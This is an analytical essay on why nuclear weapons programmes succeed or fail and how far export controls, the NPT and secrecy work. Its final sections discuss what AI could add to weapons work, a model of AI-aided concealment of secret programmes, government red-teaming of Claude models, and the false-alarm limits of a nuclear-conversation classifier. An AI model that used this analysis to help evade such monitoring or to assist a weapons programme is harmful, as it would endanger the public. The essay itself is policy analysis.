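Some political scientists think that management explains the success or failure of whole weapons programmes better than a shortage of information does. Hymans reports in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* that at least half of the programmes launched since 1970 have definitively failed, and that the successful ones have generally taken far longer than expected. Nuclear equipment and knowledge spread over the same period, which should have made later programmes easier than earlier ones.

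Hymans blames the failure of nuclear weapons programs in developing countries on rulers who undermine the professionalism of their own scientists and engineers. In a lecture reported by UofL News, he said that rulers do better when they give scientists autonomy and do not keep pushing them into politics. He also said that the developing countries that failed had outspent the developed countries that succeeded. If so, higher spending did not make up for poor management. Hymans uses this argument against what he calls "proliferation determinism", the belief that the bomb is now so easy to get that its spread is inevitable.

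In a 2012 interview with The Diplomat, Jacques E. C. Hymans acknowledged that export controls, safeguards and inspections had also had an impact in recent years. Their effect is hard to separate from that of poor management, because a badly run programme copes worse when a supplier refuses to sell to it, and a programme that keeps losing suppliers may look badly run.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraq and Libya using archives and interviews with scientists and decision makers from both countries. She found that Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened their states to keep power for themselves. According to CISAC's *Why some dictators get nuclear weapons*, Saddam fragmented Iraq's state, while Gaddafi dismantled Libya's institutions in pursuit of a "stateless state". Without working institutions, neither leader could easily supervise a large technical project. Iraq still almost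 built a nuclear weapon, while Libya did not come close, according to the Wilson Center's *Unclear Physics*.

VCDNP, a research centre in Vienna, reports that Braut-Hegghammer also gave a simpler reason for the failures: neither leader made the bomb his top priority. That reason would make her work less reassuring, because a leader can change his priorities faster than he can rebuild a state. Weak institutions explain Libya's failure well, since a Libyan official turned down Khan's first offer because the country lacked industry and skilled people. Iraq is more worrying, because its programme got a long way under a fragmented government before war and inspections ended it.

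### Getting by with less skill

The usual reply to MacKenzie and Spinardi is that people can rediscover tacit knowledge. The Soviet Union and Britain both did so. When many of Iran's centrifuges broke, its engineers found the cause by trial and error. Carrigan estimates that they lost some machines and probably weeks of work, which is a small setback for a national programme. R. Scott Kemp, an American nuclear security scholar, has argued that small teams can develop basic centrifuges without foreign help.

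A crude weapon also demands less skill than an advanced one. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that their research doesn't rule out someone building a crude device reasonably quickly by taking short cuts, as South Africa to some extent did. Most governments still need many of the harder skills, because they want a weapon that their armed forces can deliver and rely on. A terrorist group might not need those skills, but Selden thought decades later that such a group could succeed only if it was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. Short cuts also don't guarantee secrecy, since American intelligence could monitor even South Africa's small programme in reasonable detail.

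Modern tools may replace some of the remaining skill. In 2000, computer models at Los Alamos were not good enough to show conclusively that a substitute for Fogbank would work exactly as the original did. By 2007, they had improved enough for NNSA to start developing a substitute, which it planned to certify without a nuclear test. But the laboratory also had results from past nuclear tests and experienced staff to judge the output. A beginner with the same software would have neither, and would find it harder to tell good predictions from bad ones.

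Buying equipment has similar limits. Iraq was among the most successful buyers, but MacKenzie and Spinardi note that it still needed time to learn to operate what it bought. An AI tutor might shorten that kind of learning, though trainees would still need to practise.

### How to tell which explanation is right

Historians could learn more from how long a country took to build a working weapon once it had enough fissile material than from the total time to its first test. If documents matter most, countries that obtained a foreign design should have completed this stage much faster than the others. If tacit knowledge matters most, the faster countries should be those whose staff had worked in another country's weapons programme, whatever documents they had. But governments keep many of the necessary dates secret, and only ten countries have ever built nuclear weapons.

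Iran and Libya both bought centrifuge technology from Khan's network, but only Iran achieved large-scale enrichment. This suggests that designs and a supplier aren't enough, but the comparison doesn't establish whether Libya mainly lacked skilled people, a working state or the parts that never arrived.

To test the argument about management, researchers would need to judge how well a programme is run before they know how it ends, ideally by making predictions about programmes still under way. Anyone who already knows that Libya failed can find many faults in how its programme was organised. But the Manhattan Project had serious organisational problems too, and people remember it as a triumph of management because it worked.

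A laboratory could compare the effects of documents and teaching by asking several teams to reproduce a difficult industrial process unrelated to weapons. Some teams would get only the written records, others could also consult a retired expert, and others would have modern simulation software. If the organisers included teams of average ability, they could also learn how much Livermore's result depended on choosing such good physicists.

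## What the evidence says about effectiveness

Researchers cannot observe what would have happened without secrecy laws and export controls, so they have to estimate the effect of these policies by comparing countries. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, counted only seventeen countries that had pursued nuclear weapons since 1954, seven of which got them. Scholars have nevertheless proposed more than thirty factors as predictors of proliferation. With so few cases, some of these factors probably correlate with proliferation only by chance.

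Secrecy makes it uncertain even which countries have sought nuclear weapons. In 1966 American intelligence concluded that neither Australia nor Egypt was seeking them, but the data set Miller used lists both as doing so at the time. It also includes Argentina, though scholars disagree about whether Argentina ever wanted a bomb.

Successes are harder to see than failures because, as Blackford points out, a success is often a mid-level official's routine decision, while a failure makes headlines. Counting refused exports wouldn't show how well controls work, because one bad sale can outweigh many sensible refusals. Takshashila Institution's *Technology Denial Regimes* (2026) gives an example from the Cold War. After the Soviet Union bought Western machine tools for $17 million, its submarines became much quieter, and the US Defense Department estimated that compensating for this would cost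 $30 billion.

Governments also refuse sales to countries they already suspect of wanting a bomb, so refusals and weapons programmes tend to occur in the same places even if every refusal helps. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that a similar selection effect has hidden the success of sanctions. A government that drops its plans for fear of sanctions never faces them, so sanctioned countries are mostly those that the threat failed to deter.

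### Preventing, delaying, raising the cost and exposing

A control can prevent a country from getting nuclear weapons, delay its weapons program, make the program more expensive or expose it to other governments. Prevention is the hardest of these to prove, because it requires showing that the government wanted a weapon and would have got one without the control.

American control over nuclear supplies may well have helped stop Taiwan and South Korea from building nuclear weapons. Both had weapons programmes when they began building power reactors in the 1970s, and both gave them up late in that decade. According to Miller, one reason was that the United States could cut off their nuclear supplies. At a meeting in 1977, most of the Taiwanese officials present said Taiwan had to accept American demands, because nuclear power would soon provide half its electricity and the Americans controlled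 the fuel. But the United States also threatened to withdraw foreign aid and military protection, so its control of the fuel doesn't fully explain the outcome. Unlike secrecy, this kind of pressure works only on a country that already depends on foreign nuclear trade.

In the same decade, American pressure stopped planned sales of enrichment or reprocessing technology to Brazil, Iran and Pakistan, or led to stricter safeguards on them. Pakistan built a bomb anyway, using centrifuge designs that Khan had stolen. In Pakistan's case, the pressure closed off one route to the bomb and at most delayed it.

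Export controls can delay a weapons program, make it more expensive and expose it at the same time, as the cases of Khan's customers show. Blackford argues that Iran and Libya might not have needed Khan's network if export controls had failed completely, since they could have bought from established suppliers. As of 2005, those suppliers had not exported a complete enrichment or reprocessing plant since the 1970s. Dealing with smugglers probably took Iran and Libya more money and time, and it gave the CIA people to recruit, but Iran still developed an enrichment industry.

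A higher price may make little difference to a rich or determined government. Exposure helps only if other governments respond.

### Studies of foreign nuclear help

Most statistical research examines what happens after nuclear technology reaches a country, which is only indirect evidence about the controls meant to stop it. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to complete them, especially if they also faced security threats. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor increased the risk. Fuhrmann concluded that no nuclear assistance is "proliferation-proof".

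In another 2009 study, Matthew Kroenig examined a much smaller group of twelve countries that had received "sensitive" help from six suppliers. He defined this as help with building weapons or with enrichment or reprocessing plants, or the supply of significant amounts of fissile material. He found that countries that received it were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons.

If nearly all the risk comes from sensitive help, governments can guard a short list of technologies and trade fairly freely in the rest, roughly as American and NSG rules do now. If Fuhrmann is right that a university place or a research reactor also contributes, those rules leave a good deal of risk unaddressed. Kroenig was one of four scholars who responded to Fuhrmann in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010).

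It is also hard to tell whether the cooperation agreements or the interest in a bomb came first. A government already considering a bomb has good reason to sign such agreements and send students abroad, so the agreements may partly result from its interest.

In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) studied technical aid from the IAEA, which trains scientists and sends experts to member countries. Using data on aid projects since 1972, they found that countries were significantly more likely to seek weapons if they received help with the nuclear fuel cycle, the steps from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. General enthusiasm for nuclear technology doesn't explain this well, because it should have led countries seeking weapons to take more aid of every kind, yet countries not seeking weapons had slightly more projects in medicine and industry.

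Brown and Kaplow accept that aid probably makes weapons programmes cheaper and that having a weapons programme probably also makes governments want aid, but they argue that the aid contributes to proliferation in either case. The IAEA decided in 1977 not to help with enrichment or reprocessing, so for most of the period the link is between proliferation and aid for less sensitive parts of the fuel cycle. This finding is closer to Fuhrmann's position than to Kroenig's.

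### Power stations and weapons

Miller asked a narrower question, whether countries that build nuclear power stations are more likely to seek the bomb. Using data on each country for each year from 1954 to 2000, he found that countries with a power reactor running or under construction had a 0.51% chance per year of starting a weapons programme, compared with 0.20% for countries without one. The higher figure is based on only four programmes. If only finished reactors count, the result reverses, to 0.17% with a reactor, based on Argentina's programme alone, and 0.25% without.

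Countries with power reactors tend to be richer and more industrialised, which makes it easier to build weapons with or without the reactors. When Miller adjusted for this, having a reactor running or under construction raised the odds of starting a weapons programme by about 40%, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity raised the odds about sevenfold. Energy programmes were associated with lower odds of seeking weapons in seven of Miller's nine versions of the analysis, which used different definitions and adjustments, but none of the nine results was statistically significant.

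Energy programmes made little clear difference to success either. Of the nine countries that pursued weapons with an energy programme, four got them, as did three of the eight without one. North Korea is counted here among those without, but it is hard to classify because construction of a power reactor began there in 2002 and stopped the next year. If it is counted as having a programme, the figures become five out of ten with one and two out of seven without, which looks like a substantial advantage for countries with energy programmes. Because the result depends so much on one country, it can't support a confident conclusion either way.

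Miller's results don't refute Fuhrmann's, because the two measured different things. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements related to nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Miller chose not to test whether nuclear know-how in general leads to weapons, because he thought the claim was nearly tautological, since nobody can build a nuclear weapon without some know-how.

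He suggests that energy programmes help a country technically but also attract attention and make sanctions more painful. To test whether they attract attention, he used sixty declassified American intelligence assessments of countries pursuing weapons. Analysts underestimated the weapons programme in 15% of the assessments of countries with an energy programme and 52% of the others. However, they overestimated it in 48% of the assessments of countries with an energy programme and 15% of the others. They seem to have been more suspicious of countries with energy programmes without being much better informed about them. The government chooses which assessments to declassify, so the sample may be skewed.

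Countries pursuing weapons faced American sanctions in 29% of the years when they had nuclear energy programmes and 9% of the years when they did not. If Miller's explanation is right, selling a country reactors under safeguards lets other governments see some of what it is doing and gives them nuclear trade they can cut off, two advantages they would lose by denying it all nuclear technology.

### Whether the treaty makes a difference

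Thirteen quantitative studies have examined whether the NPT reduces proliferation, and CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* describes their results as varied. A country that doesn't want nuclear weapons gives up little by joining, so members might have gone without them even without the treaty.

Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in 2016 by estimating each country's general willingness to join treaties. They still found that NPT members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* draws on their work to offer two possible reasons. The treaty may make cheating riskier by giving governments more information about one another, and domestic politics may help keep members to their promises. The finding is encouraging, but a government's willingness to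 join treaties is an imperfect guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb.

CSIS also notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea's case makes this less reassuring. It left the treaty before its first test in 2006, but IAEA analysts concluded in 1992, while it was still a member, that it had probably already produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs.

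Violations may also encourage other countries to cheat. Kaplow found that from 1968 to 2010, members were more likely to pursue weapons when more violations had occurred recently. Stopping one programme may therefore discourage others, and a study that looks at each country separately would miss that part of the benefit.

In a 2024 study, Kaplow built statistical models using data from one period and tested how well they predicted proliferation in other periods. The results suggest that the causes of proliferation have changed over time, so averages for the whole nuclear age may be a poor guide to what controls can do now.

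### Kemp's argument about centrifuges

Kemp, who teaches at MIT and used to advise the State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp, 2014) that controls on technology have already been undermined, because nearly every country could now build basic gas centrifuges, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or any goods that export controls could catch.

The wartime enrichment plant at Oak Ridge employed some 12,000 people at its peak. Kemp writes that by the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant able to supply a small weapons programme. He suggests that such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

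His evidence is mainly historical. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, including Pakistan and Iran, according to MIT News' *3 Questions*. He concluded that technology stopped being a real barrier during the 1970s and 1980s. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries obtained centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, which many or most developing countries could arguably match today. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, writes that thirteen of the twenty countries that built enrichment facilities did so without outside help. The two counts may differ because a country can receive some help and still use few resources.

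American officials had worried about centrifuges long before. In 1954 Brazil secretly sent chemists to West Germany to learn about them and tried to buy some from a German company, but the American occupation authorities refused to allow the sale, according to documents published by the National Security Archive. The machines had so little capacity that Brazil would have needed many years to make enough material for a weapon. A few years later, a report by Union Carbide, a contractor to the Atomic Energy Commission, judged that a small secret plant would not be too difficult to build (published in National Security Archive, *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk*, 2012). Kemp also relies on formerly secret American and British studies. These studies are some evidence, but work that experienced nuclear contractors found easy might have been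 much harder for a beginner.

If Kemp is right, refusing an export licence can make a country's work slower and more tedious but can't stop it from enriching uranium. A small centrifuge plant is also very hard to detect from outside. He therefore wants governments to focus more on countries' reasons for seeking the bomb, by reducing threats to their security and making nuclear weapons a source of shame instead of status. He thinks most countries that could build nuclear weapons have held back largely because of their economic and security ties with countries such as the United States, and partly because of international norms.

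Kemp favours keeping export controls. He thinks they still limit access to high-performance centrifuges and to other ways of making fissile material. They can also make things harder for a badly run programme such as Libya's.

RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* models a similar process for access to dangerous AI capabilities. As the cost of a capability falls, more people have a reason to acquire it, and controls that raise the cost delay its spread only for a limited time.

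### Replies to Kemp

Many of the countries that developed centrifuges independently, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya, which pursued enrichment as part of weapons programmes, all relied heavily on foreign designs or equipment. *Preventing Illegal Exports*, a collection of lessons from smuggling cases, finds that enrichment has generally required more foreign assistance than separating plutonium. The countries seeking weapons therefore still made many purchases that export controls could target.

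Kemp could answer that these governments bought abroad because it was easier, and would have managed alone if they had to. That may be true of Pakistan and Iran, which had capable engineers, but it is much less convincing for Libya, which struggled even with a supplier.

Foreign purchases can also reveal a secret programme, as the tubing ordered for North Korea did, but they don't always. In 1983 the CIA reported "no identifiable nuclear weapon program" in Iraq, despite the country's dealings with Western suppliers. The agency had wrongly assumed that Iraq would need a large reactor.

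Stricter controls could make detection harder. If they force a government to make everything itself, intelligence agencies lose the orders, shipments and middlemen they would otherwise watch. Miller, drawing on Kemp's research, notes that most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected.

Supporters of controls can still argue that delay gives diplomacy time to work. Jenkins accepts that controls force a country to develop its own centrifuges and spend time fixing problems. Libya is the most encouraging example, because it gave up its programme before it had a working enrichment plant. Pakistan is a warning that governments may not use the extra time, since the United States put the Afghan war ahead of stopping Pakistan from getting the bomb.

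Delay may also become harder to achieve the longer controls last. Lind and Mastanduno (2025), in *Hard Then, Harder Now*, studied CoCom, the system that the United States and its allies used to restrict exports to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War. They found that the list of controlled goods grew over time, which weakened enforcement and encouraged members to break ranks, and that the Soviet Union still got key technologies. Nuclear controls have had some advantages over CoCom, because most of their targets were much weaker than the Soviet Union, and the Soviet Union itself helped found the NSG.

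### Which delays postpone the bomb

Delaying one part of a weapons programme doesn't necessarily delay the weapon. Consider a hypothetical country that needs eight years to make fissile material and three years to design a bomb, and works on both at once. Ignoring assembly time, it would have a bomb after eight years, even if the design took up to five years longer.

A state might need three years to design a bomb and eight years to produce the nuclear material for it, working on both at once. If secrecy doubles the design time to six years, the bomb is still finished in year eight, because the design is ready two years before the material. If export controls add two years to the work on material, the bomb is finished in year ten. Project planners call the sequence of tasks that determines the finishing date the "critical path", which in this example is the work on material.

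The extra two years could come from withheld production know-how as well as withheld equipment.

Different numbers give different answers:

| Situation | Material | Design | Time to a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 8 years | 3 years | 8 years |
| Design takes twice as long | 8 years | 6 years | 8 years |
| Material takes two years longer | 10 years | 3 years | 10 years |
| Enrichment has become easier | 4 years | 3 years | 4 years |
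| Enrichment is easier, but design takes twice as long | 4 years | 6 years | 6 years |
| Material is already available | None | 3 years | 3 years |
| Material is available, but design takes twice as long | None | 6 years | 6 years |

If Kemp is right that enrichment has become much easier, the fourth and fifth rows may be more realistic. In that case, doubling the design time delays the bomb by two years, whereas it makes no difference when producing the material takes eight years. A government therefore gains more from protecting design information as fissile material becomes easier to produce.

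Uncertainty about how long the work on material will take also gives controls on design some value. Suppose that work is equally likely to take four, eight or twelve years. If design takes three years, the bomb takes eight years on average. If controls lengthen design to six years, the average rises to eight years and eight months, because the bomb takes six years instead of four in the fastest case. The controls delay the bomb only if the work on material goes unusually well, but that is also when other governments have the least time to react.

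The two tasks may compete for the same people. If a country has so few good physicists that it must finish one task before starting the other, the work in the original example takes eleven years, and doubling the design time raises the total to fourteen. A large industrial country is unlikely to have this problem, but a poor country might.

Controls on design information have their full effect when someone already has fissile material, such as a government with a stockpile from a civilian programme or a terrorist group that has stolen enough for a weapon. Export controls on enrichment equipment can no longer delay either of them, and every extra month spent on the design postpones the bomb by a month.

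## What AI systems could add, and how they are tested and filtered

AI systems could shorten work on a nuclear weapon by compiling public facts, tutoring people through practical problems, or doing engineering work themselves. Each would lower a different barrier, so a system that is very good at compiling facts may be of little use for hands-on work.

### Compiling, tutoring and engineering

An AI system that compiles published information can save people the time they spend finding relevant facts and deciding which to believe. Howard Morland needed six months to assemble his article on the hydrogen bomb. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, are trained on much of the open scientific literature and can search for more within minutes. But governments and companies keep a lot of production know-how unpublished, so most of what a model could compile concerns physics and design,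 which would be most useful to someone who already has fissile material.

Collecting published claims about nuclear weapons is easier than working out which are correct. The open literature contains guesses and mistakes, and people with access to the secrets are not allowed to point them out. An AI system that repeats every claim with equal confidence leaves its user no better off, but one that could reliably reject the wrong claims would provide something like the "negative guidance" that American officials reportedly gave the French.

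Tutoring by an AI system would make tacit knowledge less of a barrier. A trainee could describe a failed step, or share a photograph or an instrument's readings, and get a list of likely causes, as an experienced colleague might give. Iran's engineers probably lost weeks finding out why their centrifuges broke, and a good tutor might have saved some of that time. However, an AI tutor can work only with what the trainee notices and reports. It also learns mainly from recorded material, which contains little tacit knowledge.

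An AI system doing engineering work would write and run simulations, design parts and interpret test results. A weapons programme would then need fewer skilled people, including for producing fissile material, which usually takes longest. Of the contributions AI could make, this one could therefore help a state most, but it also has the least public evidence.

In the earlier example, a country needs eight years for material and three for design. Using AI to halve the design time would not produce a bomb any sooner, because the material would still take eight years. If AI took two years off the work on material, the bomb would be ready two years earlier. A group that has already stolen enough material would save eighteen months if AI halved the design time.

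### What recent models can do

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that the company's newest models had solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. Neither achievement is much like running an enrichment plant, but they suggest that models can now contribute to physics and engineering as well as summarise them. The older argument that language models can only repeat their training data is therefore no longer a good reason to dismiss the risk.

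A closer comparison comes from a trial in which people used Mythos 5.2 on two difficult scientific tasks, one on viruses that infect bacteria and the other on rare-earth elements. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the results from the model's system card, the developer's safety report published with a new model. Of 32 participants, 27 thought they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for submissions made with an earlier Anthropic model.

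Yet no submission scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The system card describes the model as "highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis" but poor at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered. If the same is true of nuclear work, current models help much more with compiling information and doing calculations than with the judgement experienced designers supply. The comparison is loose because participants estimated their own gains and did not have to build anything.

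### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, ask whether AI could make secret weapons programmes harder to detect. They worry that language models may replace some of the skilled people a programme needs, and cite Jeffrey Kaplow and Ryan Musto's 2025 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons*, among the works that raise this possibility. They also argue that this could happen without developers intending it, because companies have commercial reasons to make models good at mathematics, coding and science, and those skills carry over to weapons work.

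Their mathematical model compares technologies that help a government hide a programme, such as AI and 3D printing, with technologies that help others find it, such as satellites and software that searches trade records. In 2025, concealment starts with a score of 20 and detection with a score of 50. The "Relative Advantage Index" is the concealment score minus the detection score, so it starts at −30. As the index rises, a secret programme becomes less likely to be found, though the chance of discovery never falls below 10%.

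Concealment improves along an S-shaped curve, quickly at first and then more slowly as it approaches a ceiling of 120. Allison and Herzog consider three speeds:

- In "Limited AI", concealment initially doubles about every three years, and AI models level off at roughly the ability of a capable graduate student.
- In "Disruptive AI", it doubles about every 25 months.
- In "Transformative AI", it doubles every seven months, which matches one estimate of how fast some AI capabilities have been growing.

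Detection improves in steps because governments tend to upgrade it after a crisis. It normally gains 5 points in year three and 4 in year seven, but in a "moonshot" version, where governments invest heavily and early, it gains 32 points by year six.

Allison and Herzog assume that about ten technically advanced states each have a 0.5% chance of starting a secret programme in any year, or 5% a year in total. In another version of the model, this rate can rise as high as 20% once concealment is far ahead of detection, because governments become less afraid of being caught. The expected number of undetected attempts, *R*, is the yearly rate multiplied by the chance of escaping detection, added up over ten years. The probability of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−*R*).

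| Speed of concealment | Normal detection | Moonshot detection | Normal detection, attempts can rise | Moonshot detection, attempts can rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| Disruptive AI | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| Transformative AI | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

By Allison and Herzog's figures, better detection nearly removes the risk if concealment improves slowly, but barely reduces it if concealment improves very fast. They conclude that in the fastest case governments would gain more from controlling the technology itself and reducing states' reasons to want a bomb than from better detection.

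The model is sensibly presented as a way to organise thinking rather than as a forecast, because its results depend heavily on the starting assumptions. The assumed rate of 5% a year gives an average of half an attempt per decade, and the detection rate never falls below 10%. The expected number of undetected attempts per decade therefore can't exceed 0.45, however good AI becomes. It reaches 0.40 in the Transformative scenario because concealment overtakes detection after about a year. Halving the assumed rate of attempts would halve that figure.

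The moonshot also fails because the model assumes that concealment can climb to 120, while detection reaches only 82 even after every upgrade. If physical limits kept concealment below 82, detection would be ahead again by year six at any speed of AI progress. Allison and Herzog varied some of their assumptions, but one result doesn't fit their equations. They write that raising the minimum chance of discovery from 10% to 15% halves the risk in the fastest scenarios, whereas their formula gives a fall of about 6%.

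The weakest link in the argument is between AI progress and concealment. The seven-month doubling time describes how AI models perform on tasks, and nobody has shown that a government's ability to hide an enrichment plant grows at the same pace. The plant still needs a building, electricity, uranium and equipment. AI could plausibly help concealment by reducing the number of people and foreign suppliers involved, though the size of this effect is unknown. Intelligence agencies would then have fewer chances to recruit an informer or intercept a shipment, as the CIA did with Khan's network.

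Allison and Herzog acknowledge the more optimistic view of another scholar, Montgomery, that states will struggle to absorb new technologies into their nuclear programmes, as they often have before. They answer that general-purpose AI is different because so many people already use it. As a comparison, they cite Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations. The comparison works better for a country such as Iran than for Libya, which bought centrifuges but lacked the organisation to use them.

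AI may also help those trying to detect proliferation. The organisation that monitors nuclear tests uses machine learning to distinguish explosions from earthquakes, and the IAEA is applying AI to remote monitoring and inspections. Allison and Herzog fear that inspectors will adopt such tools slowly, because new methods can wait years for approval while governments argue about sovereignty and commercial secrets.

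### Whether knowledge is still the obstacle

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most advanced AI, held workshops during 2025 with nuclear security experts and the Vienna research centre VCDNP. Its *Research Update* (2026) reached the more reassuring conclusion that the main obstacle for people trying to obtain a nuclear weapon illegally is getting suitable nuclear material, and that a lack of dangerous knowledge matters less. It suggested that strengthening security at nuclear sites might therefore be more useful than concentrating on what AI models can do.

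This agrees with most of the history of weapons programmes, but the workshop participants did not test it. They set weapons development aside because they could make little progress on it without classified information, and discussed theft and sabotage at civilian sites instead. Their conclusion is also convenient for AI companies, since it puts much of the burden on the owners of nuclear facilities. It applies less well to a government that already has enriched uranium or plutonium and lacks only a design.

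The workshops did identify a risk from AI systems compiling public information. Civilian nuclear operators publish a lot about their plants to build public trust. This carried little danger when people had to request documents and read them one by one, but an AI system can gather and compare them quickly. Experts thought this might help someone plan an attack or deceive a plant's staff. They described AI as speeding up existing threats more than creating new ones, and called their findings preliminary.

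The Frontier Model Forum mentions limiting how much sensitive information is public as one remedy. That would protect against every AI model, including foreign ones. But it would also create more of the unclassified but restricted information that Reagan's 1985 directive tried to avoid in research, and make it harder for residents and journalists to check on a nearby nuclear plant.

*Mind the Gap* (2024), a paper by safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, describes fears that AI models will help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons as hypothetical. It also calls the claim that limiting the release of model weights protects national security "unsubstantiated". Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The paper argues that the focus on these fears has distracted governments from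 the ways armed forces already use commercial AI, such as in surveillance and choosing targets.

Khlaaf's objection is somewhat weaker than it was in 2024, because models have become much better at science. However, general scientific ability is not direct evidence that a model helps anyone build a nuclear weapon, and no public experiment has measured whether one does. Her point about military uses doesn't depend on the answer, since governments could regulate those uses as well as nuclear risks.

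### Government testing behind closed doors

An AI company can't easily test its own model for nuclear risk, because staff without clearances don't know which answers are correct, and an official who told them would be revealing secrets. The government has people who know the answers and secure facilities where they can work with them. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, President Biden directed the Department of Energy to develop, through NNSA, the ability to test AI models quickly for nuclear and radiological risks, including with classified tests.

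NNSA had already begun working with Anthropic that April. According to Anthropic, NNSA staff spent a year "red teaming" its Claude models in a secure environment, trying to draw out harmful answers to find weaknesses. Whether such an answer would be Restricted Data is a separate legal question.

Anthropic's account does not describe what the testers learned, including whether Claude gave dangerous answers, how its help compared with an ordinary internet search, or whether later versions were more capable. Publishing some of this could show a weapons programme which questions are worth asking. But the secrecy also keeps the best evidence on the question Khlaaf raises from her and everyone else outside the government and the company.

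Recently published AI safety material concentrates on dangers other than nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same model with different safeguards, and Fable's stronger safeguards concern cybersecurity and biology. Mowshowitz's long commentary on their system card has sections on biological threats and cybersecurity but none on nuclear weapons. When OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra, it said the model was its first to reach the "Critical" level of its risk framework, which it did for cybersecurity.

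This emphasis has at least two possible explanations. Developers may consider nuclear risk smaller, because an attacker needs fissile material as well as advice, or they may leave the testing to government testers who don't publish their results. These explanations have very different implications for whether current safeguards are adequate, but the public can't tell which is correct.

### How the nuclear classifier works

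Anthropic and NNSA have published more about a filter they developed together. It is a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, and Anthropic compares it to a spam filter. They built it in several steps:

1. NNSA used its year of testing to draw up a list of risk indicators, signs that separate worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a level of classification that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic.
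2. Anthropic turned the indicators into a classifier that can label conversations as they happen.
3. Starting from examples that NNSA provided, Anthropic generated artificial test prompts, some harmful and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk of nuclear weapons*.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the correct labels.
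5. Anthropic adjusted the classifier in response and repeated the process.

Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA didn't have to reveal its secrets and Anthropic didn't have to hand over its users' conversations. The list of indicators resembles the guides that the Department of Energy's derivative classifiers use, but a company applies it to private conversations, and a machine screens them first.

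In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. Anthropic then began using it on some of Claude's real traffic.

Real conversations were more varied than the test prompts. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier flagged some conversations that were only about current affairs. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with a second tool that summarises several flagged conversations together, which provides more context. The classifier also caught harmful test questions from Anthropic employees who didn't know it was running. This is a better test than one where participants know what is being measured, but the employees had made their questions deliberately concerning, and Anthropic didn't report how many the classifier caught or missed.

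Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) points to the difficulty that a legitimate researcher and someone trying to build a bomb can ask the same question. More accurate software may not solve this, because a classifier can judge what a conversation is about but often has little evidence of who is asking or why. Export licensing officials have the same problem when a buyer describes a plausible civilian project, though they can at least demand documents and make inquiries.

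### What the test results mean

About 73% of the test prompts were harmful, judging from the published error rates. The classifier got 3.8% of all prompts wrong and made no mistakes on harmless ones, so all its errors were harmful prompts that it missed. It missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, and 3.8 divided by 5.2 is 0.73. If the test had about 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 harmless, and the classifier missed about 11.

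Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of such prompts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80, so by the usual statistical standard, the test is consistent with any false-alarm rate up to about 3.7%. That range assumes the prompts resemble real conversations, and the current-affairs mistakes suggest that they only partly did.

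Small error rates matter because harmful conversations are presumably very rare. Suppose that one conversation in 100,000 is harmful and the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million conversations, ten are harmful and the classifier catches nine or ten of them. It also flags about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,060 is real. Other false-alarm rates give these results:

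| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged per million | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 3.7% | 37,000 | About 1 in 3,900 |
| 1% | 10,000 | About 1 in 1,060 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| 0.001% | 10 | About 1 in 2 |

Anthropic would need to test more than 300,000 harmless conversations with no false alarms to show that the false-alarm rate is low enough for half of all flags to be correct.

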